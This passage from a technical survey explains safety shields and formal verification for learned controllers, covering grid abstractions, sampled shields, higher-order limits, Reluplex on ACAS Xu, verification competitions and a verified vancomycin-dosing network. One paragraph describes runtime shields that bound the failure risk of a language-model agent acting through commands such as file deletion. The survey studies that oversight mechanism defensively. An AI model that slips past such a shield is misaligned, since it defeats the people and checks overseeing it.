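Galesloot and colleagues added the shield to two algorithms that improve an existing policy from data, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times on four benchmarks. Shielding helped most with small datasets. In a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded results were better than the average unshielded result at every dataset size. On a frozen lake with holes, shielded policies learned from small datasets avoided the holes but never reached the goal. With enough data, shielded and unshielded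 policies performed about equally well.

For continuous states, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, use data to estimate a probabilistic invariant set. From every state in the set, some policy keeps the system inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε. They assume that the transition probabilities are a weighted sum of known features with unknown weights, and that engineers can supply an initial safe set. Their confidence statement covers a set chosen before looking at the data. It does not automatically apply if the same data are also used to search for the set or to update the shield during operation, a use they describe as a practical template.

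*Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) avoids this problem by making the confidence statement about the whole model at once, so it holds for every shield derived from the model, including one chosen with the same data. The plant is a computer system, and the controller is a language model that acts through commands such as deleting a file. The data are ordinary logs, in which earlier results influence which commands come next. To keep the statistics valid, the method fixes in advance how many outcomes of each command it will use and discards any extras.

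Baheri and Wei bound the probability of failure over the whole run without a budget. Their recursion takes the maximum over all permitted actions, whereas the earlier recursions take the minimum, so it computes the risk of the most dangerous controller the shield would allow. In the example with A and B, this risk is 0.34. To meet a limit of 0.1, the shield would have to forbid B completely unless the state recorded how often the controller had used it. The method also relies on a stop command that is always safe, which software can often provide but a drone in the air cannot.

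In their tests, seven controllers produced no unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent. In one test, the logs contained no example of one hazard. A shield based on point estimates certified the system as safe and then failed. Their shield remained sound because it also allowed for possible outcomes absent from the logs.

"With high probability" has a different meaning for each method:

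| Method | What the failure limit covers | What holds with high probability |
|---|---|---|
| Hamel-De le Court and colleagues, 2026 | The whole run | All intervals from the simulator samples contain the true probabilities (95% in the experiments) |
| Galesloot and colleagues | Each action, if the safest behaviour follows | All intervals from the fixed dataset contain the true probabilities (90% in the experiments) |
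| Hashimoto and colleagues | N steps from a state in the set | The computed safe states really are safe, for a set fixed in advance |
| Baheri and Wei | A task of bounded length, for every controller behind the shield | The logs yield confidence sets that all contain the true probabilities |

### When the drone cannot see its state

More wind data do not help a drone that does not know its position. A partially observable MDP models this uncertainty by separating the true state from what the controller observes. Suppose a camera image fits two cells, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If flying north has no risk in the first cell and a risk of 0.3 in the second, its overall risk is 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.

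A shield could apply its threshold to this average, but it would have to update the probabilities after every observation, and these probabilities can take infinitely many values. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes that computing policies for such models is hard or even undecidable. A simpler method tracks only which states are possible and treats them like the car's imprecise distance reading, so a worst-case shield of this kind would block flying north. As with the traffic light shield, tracking sets of states can take a lot of computation, because 20 possible cells have about a million subsets.

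The article cites Carr and colleagues' *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023) as evidence that conservative shields, which allow only some of the safe actions, are feasible for non-trivial examples. These shields guarantee safety and can speed up learning. The guarantee is relative to a given model of the plant and its sensors, so it doesn't involve a confidence level for sampled data. If the camera can confuse two cells that the model treats as distinguishable, the shield may approve an action that is safe in only one of them.

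## A braking car and a bouncing ball: shields for continuous motion

The drones in the last two sections flew over grids, so their models had finitely many states. A real car's speed and distance from a wall vary continuously, so the backward search cannot list every state. The usual remedy is to divide the state space into finitely many cells and solve a safety game over the cells.

Take a continuous version of the car and the wall, with the distance d in metres and the speed v in metres per second. As before, each step changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and a step now lasts one second. The construction has three steps:

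1. Divide the states into cells, such as squares of one metre by one metre per second. A cell counts as safe only if every state in it is safe.
2. For every cell and action, find all the cells that the plant can reach from any state in the cell.
3. Solve the resulting safety game, in which the environment picks one of the reachable cells.

At run time, the shield looks up the cell that contains the current state and allows the actions stored for it.

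If a car in the cell with d between 4 and 5 and v between 2 and 3 brakes, its new speed is between 1 and 2, and it ends up between 2 and 4 metres from the wall. That range covers two cells, and the environment may pick either. A car at d = 4.9 and v = 2.1 would end up at 3.8 metres, but the game also allows 2.2 metres, the result for a car at d = 4.1 and v = 2.9. Each later step adds more of this imprecision.

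For cells of width h, the game requires a distance of 3 + 4h metres at 3 m/s. The car itself needs only slightly more than the 3 metres it covers under full braking.

| Cell width h | Required distance at 3 m/s | Cells for 100 m of road and speeds up to 10 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 m | 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5 m | 4,000 |
| 0.1 | 3.4 m | 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 3.04 m | 10,000,000 |

A coarse grid therefore blocks many safe actions, and each tenfold refinement in two dimensions multiplies the number of cells by 100.

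### Which errors preserve the guarantee

The guarantee carries over to the plant only if the successors computed in step 2 are an over-approximation, meaning that they include every reachable cell. Otherwise, the plant may enter a cell that was left out. Including extra cells makes the shield more cautious because it gives the environment more moves.

*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) states this condition as a feedback refinement relation. Every action available in a cell of the abstraction must also be available in the plant, and every move of the plant must have a matching move between cells. *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers* (2015) proves that the relation is necessary and sufficient for transferring a controller from the cells to the plant in this way. *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric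 Safety Specifications* (2025) describes its grid-based procedure as "sound but incomplete", meaning that any shield it finds is safe, but it may fail to find one even when one exists.

Suppose an engineer instead simulates only the centre of each cell on the one-metre grid. From d = 4.5 and v = 2.5, braking leads to exactly 3 metres, so the game includes only one of the two cells reachable from that starting cell. The solution to this smaller game requires a distance of 4 metres for all speeds between 3 and 4 m/s. But a car at 3.9 m/s covers 2.9 + 1.9 + 0.9 = 5.7 metres while braking, so the shield would approve states from which a crash is certain.

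For this car, it would be enough to simulate the worst corner of each cell, where the distance is shortest and the speed is highest, because a car that starts closer and faster than another stays closer and faster after the same action. Control theorists call such plants monotone. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) uses two abstractions of a monotone vehicle model to measure how conservative a grid is. One yields a sound controller but underestimates the safe region, the other overestimates it, and the true region lies between the two. At a precision of 0.5 in both state variables, the sound controller covered almost the whole true region.

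The game also checks safety only when the controller acts, unless step 2 covers the motion in between. A car at 30 m/s with a control period of 0.1 seconds moves 3 metres per step, so a model that leaves out the motion between steps could miss a collision with a thin barrier.

### Sampling a bouncing ball

Many plants have no known worst corner. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) studies a ball that a player must keep bouncing. The state is the ball's height p and velocity v. Every 0.1 seconds the player may hit the ball downwards, but a hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres up. Each bounce preserves a random 85 to 97 per cent of the ball's speed. The player loses if the ball is within a centimetre of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less.

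The ball is a hybrid system because its velocity jumps at every bounce and hit. Brorholt and colleagues compare two ways to find the reachable cells. The first uses JuliaReach, a tool that over-approximates the states the ball can reach within a time step. The second simulates evenly spaced points in each cell and records the cells in which they land. With four points per dimension, each cell has 16 starting points.

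| Cell width | Cells | Method | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 2 points per dimension | 1 min 50 s | Unsafe run found |
| 0.02 | 900,000 | 4 points per dimension | 2 min 14 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 4 points per dimension | 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | 16 points per dimension | 56 min 32 s | No unsafe run found |
| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.002 | 24 h 30 min | Initial state counted as unsafe |
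| 0.01 | 3.6 million | JuliaReach, time step 0.001 | 41 h 5 min | Safe by construction |

Sampling was about 130 times faster on the same grid, but it under-approximates the reachable cells, so the proof no longer applies and the evidence for safety is statistical. Brorholt and colleagues ran a million episodes with an agent that chose at random among the allowed actions, because a trained agent might rarely test the shield. They report at least 99.9999 per cent safety for the ball with 99 per cent confidence. A million episodes without a failure support only about 99.9995 per cent, the figure they give for their other systems. If an episode lasts 120 seconds, the lower figure allows one failure in roughly 300 days of continuous play.

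The same method produced shields for three other systems:

| System | Requirement | Cells | Points per dimension | Synthesis time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | Follow a car without hitting it | 190,000 | 2 | 1 min 50 s | Initial state counted as unsafe |
| Cruise control | | 1.5 million | 4 | 35 min 55 s | No unsafe run found |
| Voltage converter | Stay within 0.5 V of 15 V | 310,000 | 2 | 41 s | No unsafe run found |
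| Voltage converter | | 310,000 | 3 | 1 min 50 s | Initial state counted as unsafe |
| Voltage converter | | 7.0 million | 4 | 1 h 19 min | No unsafe run found |
| Oil pump | Keep the oil volume within limits | 280,000 | 2 | 3 min 7 s | Initial state counted as unsafe |
| Oil pump | | 1.1 million | 4 | 5 h 23 min | No unsafe run found |

The voltage converter shows how the two kinds of error can offset each other. On the coarse grid, three points per dimension revealed transitions that two points had missed, and these prevented the controller from winning from the initial state. The two-point shield existed only because its game lacked those transitions. It still passed every test run, presumably because the coarse cells had already made the game too pessimistic.

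*Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that automates the method. The tool built a 1.43-million-cell shield for the bouncing ball in 218 seconds, and a controller trained under this shield was safe in all 10,000 test runs. Because neighbouring cells often allow the same actions, the tool then merged the cells into 2,972 rectangular regions, which makes the shield easier to store on a small device.

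The tool leaves some modelling decisions to the user, and these affect safety. For example, the grid is bounded, and a fast ball can leave it. The shield allows more hits if the user declares the region outside the grid safe, but forbids hitting a ball that is already too fast if the user declares that region unsafe. Omitting a variable that matters for safety can also make the shield unsound.

### Growth with the number of dimensions

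The ball has only two continuous variables, and each additional variable multiplies the number of cells. The table assumes 100 cells per dimension and a speed of about 3,200 cells per second, the same as in the 19-minute computation.

| Dimensions | Cells | Synthesis time at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 3 seconds |
| 3 | 10^6 | 5 minutes |
| 4 | 10^8 | 9 hours |
| 6 | 10^12 | 10 years |

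These estimates are optimistic, because four points per dimension require 16 simulations per cell and action in two dimensions but 4,096 in six. At one byte per cell, the six-dimensional shield would also take up a terabyte of storage before any merging.

Refining the grid also improves accuracy less per added cell as the dimension grows. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) derives an error bound for gridded models in which a key term shrinks in proportion to the cell width, while the number of cells grows exponentially with the dimension. Halving the width takes 4 times as many cells in two dimensions and 64 times as many in six. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (2025) reports a consensus among researchers about this bottleneck, and Hashimoto and colleagues restrict their grid-based invariant sets to low-dimensional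 states for the same reason.

### Coordinates that fit the motion

Sometimes the shape of the cells causes the difficulty. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen et al., 2024) gives the example of a point that circles a round obstacle at a constant radius and never hits it. On a coarse square grid, however, some point in a neighbouring cell moves into a cell that overlaps the obstacle, which makes the neighbouring cell unsafe too. The unsafe region spreads in this way until no safe cell remains. In polar coordinates, with the angle and the radius as axes, the point stays in its own band of cells, and the search marks no further cells as unsafe.

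For the ball, they replace height with mechanical energy. For a mass of one kilogram, the energy is E = 9.81p + v²/2, where p is height and v is velocity, and it stays constant while the ball is in the air. The ball needs at least 39.24 joules to reach 4 metres, where the player can hit it. The worst bounce preserves 85 per cent of the speed and therefore about 72 per cent of the energy, so a ball that bounces with less than about 54.3 joules may never reach 4 metres again. This threshold is a curve on a grid of height and velocity but a straight line on a grid of energy and velocity, which takes far fewer cells to follow.

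| System | New coordinates | Cells before | Cells after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite among obstacles | Angle and radius | 176,400 | 27,300 |
| Bouncing ball | Energy and velocity | 520,000 | 650 |
| Pole balanced on a cart | Angle, and angular velocity relative to a fitted curve | 900 | 400 |

The new ball shield took 1.3 seconds to compute. Brorholt and colleagues compare this with the 19 minutes that the 2023 method took for 3.6 million cells, which implies a speedup by a factor of about 900. But the 2023 method took only 2 minutes 14 seconds for 900,000 cells, so the speedup over a grid of 520,000 cells is probably closer to 100 than to 900.

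The transformation preserves soundness if the algorithm maps each whole cell back to the original coordinates, applies the motion there and maps all the results forward again. The experiments used sampling for this step, so they have the same statistical limitation as the earlier experiments.

A better-fitting grid can also improve performance. The satellite earns rewards by visiting destinations. Its average return was 1.12 without a shield, 0.79 with the original shield and 1.50 with the transformed one. The original shield blocked a wide ring of safe states around the central obstacle.

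Finding suitable coordinates requires knowledge of the plant. Energy and velocity work for the ball, but energy and height leave no safe cells because they do not determine whether the ball is rising or falling. No useful constant of motion was available for the pole, so the researchers ran the backward search for three steps on a coarse grid and fitted a cubic curve to the middle of the remaining region. A 20 × 20 grid has no safe cells in the original coordinates but yields a shield in the new ones.

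### Limits on speed, acceleration and jerk

A car can avoid every wall and still injure its passengers by braking too hard. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, build shields that also limit acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Their car moves on a grid of positions, and the shield calculates the other quantities from past positions. If s_t is the position at step t and each step lasts one unit of time, then:

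- speed is s_t − s_{t−1};
- acceleration is s_t − 2s_{t−1} + s_{t−2};
- jerk is s_t − 3s_{t−1} + 3s_{t−2} − s_{t−3}.

Speed has order 1, acceleration order 2 and jerk order 3. A limit of order k involves k + 1 consecutive positions. The shield needs to remember only k of them, including the current one, because the proposed action would produce the last. It checks every position that action could lead to.

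Remembering fewer than k positions may not be enough. Suppose a car cannot reverse, its speed is at most 4, its acceleration is between −2 and 2, and its jerk is between −1 and 1. Two cars are 3 cells from a wall and were 6 cells away one step earlier, so both have speed 3. One step before that, the first car was 9 cells away and the second was 10.

The first car has been driving at constant speed, so the jerk limit allows it to slow only to speed 2, which takes it to 1 cell from the wall. It has already lost, because at the next step speed 1 would mean a crash, while speed 0 would require an acceleration of −2, and the jerk limit would then force the car to reverse one step later. The second car is already braking, so it can slow to speed 1 and then to 0, stopping 2 cells from the wall. A shield that remembered only two positions could not distinguish the cars.

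Cano and colleagues prove that, for every k ≥ 2, a controller may need to remember the last k states. In their construction, the environment reveals one bit, the play passes through k − 1 identical cells, and the controller must then reproduce the bit. A controller that remembers k states still has the bit, but one that remembers k − 1 has only the identical cells.

### Solving the limits in order

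Storing past positions enlarges the game much as adding dimensions does. A road with 100 positions has a million possible sequences of three positions. The simplest algorithm, which Cano and colleagues call the baseline, stores k + 1 positions and solves an ordinary safety game over these histories. Their direct algorithm computes the same shield but stores only k positions.

The iterative algorithm solves the limits one order at a time, first finding the positions from which the car can avoid the walls, then adding the speed limit, the acceleration limit and so on. If a short history is losing, every longer history that ends with it is losing too, so the algorithm never builds the longer histories. On the road with 100 positions, a car that never reverses and has a maximum speed of 4 has at most 2,500 permitted triples instead of a million. This pruning is exact, so the shield is still maximally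 permissive.

The researchers tested all three algorithms on a car in a two-dimensional grid, with a disturbance of up to one cell in each direction and a time limit of 60 seconds. The last column shows the share of states the iterative algorithm had pruned before solving each order from the third up.

| Instance | Highest order | Baseline | Direct | Iterative | States pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
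| 1 | 3 | 39.7 s | 1.92 s | 1.37 s | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | over 60 s | 3.7 s | 3.9 s | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | over 60 s | 48.1 s | 19.1 s | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| 4 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | 24.3 s | 89.5%, 89.7% |
| 5 | 4 | over 60 s | over 60 s | over 60 s | 0%, 0% |
| 6 | 5 | 52.8 s | 8.1 s | 2.54 s | 0%, 56.8%, 90.0% |
| 7 | 5 | 46.5 s | 5.44 s | 6.52 s | 0%, 0%, 58.7% |
| 8 | 5 | 4.27 s | 1.17 s | 0.295 s | 0%, 66.8%, 92.9% |
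| 9 | 5 | 20.7 s | 2.82 s | 1.08 s | 88.6%, 88.7%, 88.3% |
| 10 | 5 | 27.2 s | 3.29 s | 1.34 s | 85.2%, 85.4%, 84.9% |

The baseline exceeded the time limit on four instances, the direct algorithm on two and the iterative algorithm on one. Instances 4 and 5 use the same grid of about 65,000 positions, but instance 5 permits higher speeds and stronger acceleration. As a result, the early orders remove almost nothing and the later ones have to handle far more histories. Looser limits can therefore make a shield harder to compute. In instances 2 and 7, which also had little pruning, the iterative algorithm was slightly slower than the direct one.

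In simulated drives towards a wall, a shield that limited only speed allowed an average of 2.5 violations per drive of the acceleration limit and 3.55 of the combined limits up to jerk. A shield of order 3 prevented both kinds of violation.

These guarantees hold for the grid model, and Cano and colleagues leave the effect on the continuous motion as an open question. If a sensor rounds each position to the nearest cell, each position can be off by up to half a cell. The weights in the jerk formula are 1, 3, 3 and 1, so the calculated jerk can be off by up to 4 cells per step cubed, four times the limit in the two-car example. Smaller cells reduce this error, but in two dimensions, halving their width multiplies the number of three-position histories by about 64.

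## An aircraft collision avoidance network: verifying the network itself

Decision tables for moving vehicles grow as quickly as grid-based shields. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally relied on a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Engineers worried that certified flight hardware could not hold it, so they trained 45 small neural networks to approximate the table in less than 3 megabytes. Earlier certification work had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but testing cannot cover every input to a network. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses the 45 networks to test an algorithm that does cover every input.

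Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation determine which of the 45 networks applies. The outputs are scores for five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

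The network has six hidden layers between its inputs and outputs, with 300 nodes in total. Each node computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Open-loop verification proves statements of the form "if the input lies in region X, the output lies in region Y". One ACAS Xu property requires a strong right turn whenever the intruder is near and approaching from the left. The verifier searches that region for an input at which another advisory scores no higher than strong right. If it proves that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole region.

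| Property | Networks | Result in 2017 | Time for solved cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: for a distant, much slower intruder, the clear-of-conflict score stays below a threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2: in similar conditions, clear of conflict never has the worst score | 36 | Proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: with an intruder directly ahead, the advisory is never clear of conflict | 42 each | Proved | 8 and 3.5 hours |
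| 5: strong right for a near intruder from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10: consistent advisories in a given region | 1 each | Proved | 50, 28 and 5.5 hours |
| 7: no strong turn when vertical separation is large | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8: after "weak left" with large vertical separation, only weak left or clear of conflict | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

Katz and colleagues accepted the 35 violations of property 2 because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8, however, was a real error, because the network's output differed from the original table. Simulations had also shown this difference, and the researchers planned to retrain the network.

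### How Reluplex searches

Fixing which nodes have positive inputs reduces the network to linear equations and inequalities, which the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, can solve. But 300 nodes have 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations of positive and negative inputs.

Reluplex puts off that choice. It represents each node by two variables, the node's values before and after the ReLU, and at first allows them to violate the ReLU. Simplex finds values that satisfy the linear constraints, and Reluplex then repairs the violations. For example, if a node has the value 0 before the ReLU and 0.5 after it, Reluplex can raise the first value to 0.5 and adjust the other variables to match. It splits the problem into two cases, one for each piece of the ReLU, only after five repairs of the same node.

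The algorithm also tightens the bounds on each variable as it runs, which settles many nodes without a split. Splitting on about 10 per cent of the nodes was often enough to settle the rest. On eight simpler test questions with a four-hour limit, Reluplex answered each within 93 seconds, while the best general-purpose solver answered three.

The implementation used floating-point arithmetic, which rounds results. Katz and colleagues monitored the rounding error and corrected it when it grew too large, but they state that this does not guarantee a sound answer, so their results are slightly weaker than mathematical proofs.

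### Why some small networks are hard to verify

Katz and colleagues also prove that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a property is NP-complete. A proposed violation is easy to check by running the network, but no known algorithm finds one quickly in every case.

The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. In a 3-SAT problem, each clause lists three statements, at least one of which must be true, and the question is whether some assignment satisfies every clause. If q₁, q₂ and q₃ are 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU can evaluate a clause:

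y = 1 − max(0, 1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

If all three literals in a clause are false, y = 0, and if at least one is true, y = 1. A final node adds up the y values, and the total equals the number of clauses only if every clause is true. Extra ReLUs keep the real-valued inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network could therefore solve every 3-SAT problem quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that such an algorithm exists. This result concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out fast proofs for the networks engineers use.

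### Bound propagation and case splitting

The fastest verifiers today work mainly by bound propagation. They start with the range of each input and calculate a range for every node, layer by layer. The output range over-approximates the network's possible outputs, so if it satisfies the property, the network does too.

A network that computes y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) for x between 0 and 2 has an output range of 0 to 1. Interval arithmetic gives 0 to 2 for the first term and 0 to 1 for the second, so its bounds on the difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are too wide because interval arithmetic treats the two terms as independent, although both depend on x.

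Splitting at x = 1 fixes whether the second ReLU is active on each side. When x is below 1, it outputs zero, so y = x. When x is above 1, it outputs x − 1, so y = x − (x − 1) = 1. The verifier must keep the ReLU outputs as expressions in x for the x terms to cancel.

| Method | Computed range of y |
|---|---|
| Intervals | −1 to 2 |
| Intervals, split at x = 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Linear expressions, split at x = 1 | 0 to 1 |

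A verifier can also enclose an unsettled ReLU between two straight lines. Here ReLU(x − 1) lies below x/2 and above α(x − 1) for any slope α between 0 and 1. So y is at least x − x/2, which is never negative, and at most x − α(x − 1), which is never more than 2 − α. This upper bound falls from 2 at α = 0 to 1 at α = 1, where the bounds give the exact range without any split. Optimising such slopes is one of the main techniques in α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier.

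In larger networks the lines leave gaps that accumulate from layer to layer. The verifier then uses branch and bound. It computes bounds for the whole region and stops if they prove the property. Otherwise it splits the region or an unsettled ReLU and repeats the calculation for each part. The search ends when the verifier proves the property for every part, finds a real violation, or runs out of time.

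### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verifiers every year at VNN-COMP, which runs all the tools on cloud computers of equal cost. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN won, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that α,β-CROWN won again, against twelve other tools. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108, and PyRAT came third.

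The 2026 competition included the ten ACAS Xu properties, with properties 1 to 4 applied to all 45 networks. Each of the 186 problems had a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools solved all of them, with 139 proofs and 47 violations, so property 7 now has an answer too. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 problems, which, judging by their order, test property 1 on the 45 networks. Reluplex had averaged 2.7 hours per network on the 41 it could solve. Faster hardware accounts for some of the difference.

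SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, searches for violations and then propagates bounds without splitting. It proved only 54 of the 139 ACAS Xu properties that hold, which shows how much splitting contributes.

Several other benchmarks come from control:

| Benchmark | What the tools must prove | Inputs | Parameters | Average time limit | Result in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advisories meet ten properties | 5 | 13,000 | 116 s | Three tools solved all 186 |
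| LinearizeNN | An aircraft taxiing controller stays close to a linear model | 4 | 203,000 | 15 min | Nine tools solved all 60 |
| Cersyve | A neural safety certificate is valid for the whole state space | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | about 90 s | Three tools solved all 12 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Lyapunov conditions hold for a quadrotor controller | 6 | 275 | about 30 s | Two tools solved all 80, the next best 9 |
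| Adaptive cruise control | Nonlinear properties of one network | not reported | not reported | about 100 s | One tool solved all 50 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN solved all 18 problems for an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those problems allow only one pixel to change. For two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, it proved only 123 of 200 properties within the limit of 100 seconds each.

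Another tool, ACT, claimed proofs for all 200 and received full points because no competitor produced a valid counterexample. The competition can check a counterexample by running the network, but it has no such test for a claimed proof. The 2026 results list 94 incorrect or unsupported answers from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN. A long-term goal, according to Ladner and colleagues, is for tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until they do, an engineer who relies on a verifier must trust that it has no bugs.

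### When a correct advisory comes too late

Even if a network provably advises a strong right turn whenever a near intruder approaches from the left, the aircraft can still collide. An aircraft flying at 200 metres per second and turning at 3 degrees per second moves about 130 metres sideways in the first 5 seconds of the turn and about 1,900 metres in the first 20. Avoiding a collision therefore also depends on when the advisory arrives and what the intruder does, which the property does not cover.

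The effect of an advisory also depends on the ones that follow. Each turn changes the geometry, and each advisory helps select the next network. An aircraft told to turn alternately left and right would barely leave its original course, even if each advisory satisfied a property that covers only a single moment. Katz and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested combining their method with earlier work that identified regions in which an ACAS X lookup table cannot lead to a collision.

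Closed-loop verifiers do include the plant, but *Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) points out that the verifiers' approximation errors compound over time, so these tools cannot give guarantees that hold indefinitely.

### A proved set of safe actions

VerSAILLE, a method by Teuber and colleagues, divides the proof into two parts. In the first, which concerns only the plant, engineers define a control envelope that lists the permitted actions for each state, and prove that any controller that stays within it is safe forever. They write this proof in differential dynamic logic, which handles systems that combine discrete decisions with differential equations, and check it with the proof assistant KeYmaera X. In the second part, a verifier examines only the network and proves that its output always lies within the envelope. According to Sirman and colleagues, the guarantee then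 holds for unlimited time for any network that passes, and Teuber and colleagues demonstrated this on airborne collision avoidance benchmarks.

The example of the car and the wall shows how the two parts fit together. If the controller chooses speed w, the car moves w cells and must then still be in the winning region, so its current distance from the wall must be at least w(w + 1)/2 + 1.

| Distance from the wall | Highest speed the network may choose |
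|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 or 3 | 1 |
| 4 to 6 | 2 |
| 7 or more | 3 |

The table is an ordinary input-output property, and the verifier needs to check it only for states in the winning region, without simulating any drives. If the network satisfies the property, the car stays in the winning region and never hits the wall.

This also changes which properties are worth proving. The ten ACAS Xu properties describe reasonable advice, while an envelope property follows from a proof about the motion of the aircraft. Finding the envelope becomes the hard part, and a network that behaves safely may still fail verification if the envelope is too narrow.

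### A drug dose every 12 hours

Sirman and colleagues apply the same division to a network that doses the antibiotic vancomycin. Too much of the drug can damage the kidneys, and too little may leave the infection untreated. Every 12 hours the network takes the drug concentration, body temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight as input and returns a dose. It has two hidden layers with 128 and 64 nodes.

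The plant is the patient. In the model, a dose D raises the concentration after time t by

C(D, t) = D·k_a / (V_d(k_a − k_e)) · (e^(−k_e·t) − e^(−k_a·t)),

where k_a describes how fast the body absorbs the drug, k_e how fast it eliminates it, and V_d the volume in which the drug spreads. The contribution rises to a peak at t = ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a − k_e) and then falls. For a given patient, the peak is simply the dose multiplied by a constant M.

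The network therefore needs to satisfy only one linear condition. If c is the current concentration and f(c) is the dose, then c + M·f(c) must not exceed the safe limit. If k_a is 1 per hour, k_e is 0.1 per hour and V_d is 50 litres, the peak comes after about 2.6 hours, and each milligram adds at most M = 0.0155 mg/l. With a limit of 20 mg/l and a current concentration of 12 mg/l, the network may give at most about 517 mg.

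The proof for all future doses is by induction. When the next dose is due, every earlier dose has passed its peak, so the concentration from those doses can only fall. The new dose adds at most M·f(c), and the condition keeps the total below the limit. The researchers checked this argument in the proof assistant Rocq and verified the network with Marabou. Vehicle, a specification language, translates the same condition for both tools.

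The theorem as stated has a small gap because its total includes only drug from the network's doses and omits any already in the blood at the start. The same induction would cover that drug if its concentration only falls.

The guarantee also depends on the patient's constants. If the true volume is 40 litres instead of 50, the 517 mg dose adds 10 mg/l instead of 8, and the concentration reaches 22 mg/l. The researchers adjusted the volume for age and weight when they generated the training data, but they had to use a fixed value in the verified condition to keep it linear.

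Rocq accepts Marabou's result as an axiom without checking a proof of it, so a bug in Marabou or in the translation could invalidate the theorem. The researchers also did not evaluate how well the network treats patients. A network that gave almost no vancomycin would satisfy the safety condition but let the infection spread.

### A shield only where the proof failed

When a proof fails, branch and bound can still divide the input space into regions where the property is proved and regions where it is violated or undecided. Verification-guided shielding, which Corsi and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses this division at run time. The network acts alone in the proved regions, and a shield checks its actions everywhere else.

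Suppose a verifier proves that the network obeys the car's speed limits everywhere except at speed 2 and distances of 4 to 6 cells, where the network sometimes accelerates. The shield then has to run only in those three states. But the verifier must check the same rule that the shield enforces, or the network could drive the car into a lost state before the shield takes over.

The time saved depends on how often the controller enters the unproved regions. The GridWorld shield of Rodríguez and colleagues added 182 to 251 per cent to the run time when it checked every step. If a similar shield ran on only a tenth of the steps, the overhead would fall to about 18 to 25 per cent, plus the time to look up the region. The saving would be smaller for a robot that spends most of its time near obstacles, if those are the states where proofs fail. Like any verification result, the division into regions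 has to be recomputed after the network is retrained.

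## Adaptive cruise control: verifying the network together with the vehicle

Unlike an open-loop proof, closed-loop verification accounts for how the plant moves after each action and what the network does in the resulting state. Developers of closed-loop verifiers compare their tools every year at ARCH-COMP, a friendly competition. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes its 12 benchmarks for neural network controllers and the latest results. In one benchmark, an adaptive cruise control network keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead.

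### The benchmark

Each car has a position x, a speed v and an acceleration a, which follow the equations

dx/dt = v, dv/dt = a, da/dt = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where c is the commanded acceleration. A car takes about half a second to respond to a new command, and the last term models air drag. The network has five layers of 20 neurons each. Every 0.1 seconds it receives the set speed (30 m/s), the desired time gap (1.4 seconds), its own car's speed, the distance to the lead car and the relative speed. It returns a command, which its car follows until the next update.

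| Quantity at the start | Lead car | Following car |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 90 to 110 m | 10 to 11 m |
| Speed | 32 to 32.2 m/s | 30 to 30.2 m/s |
| Acceleration | 0 | 0 |

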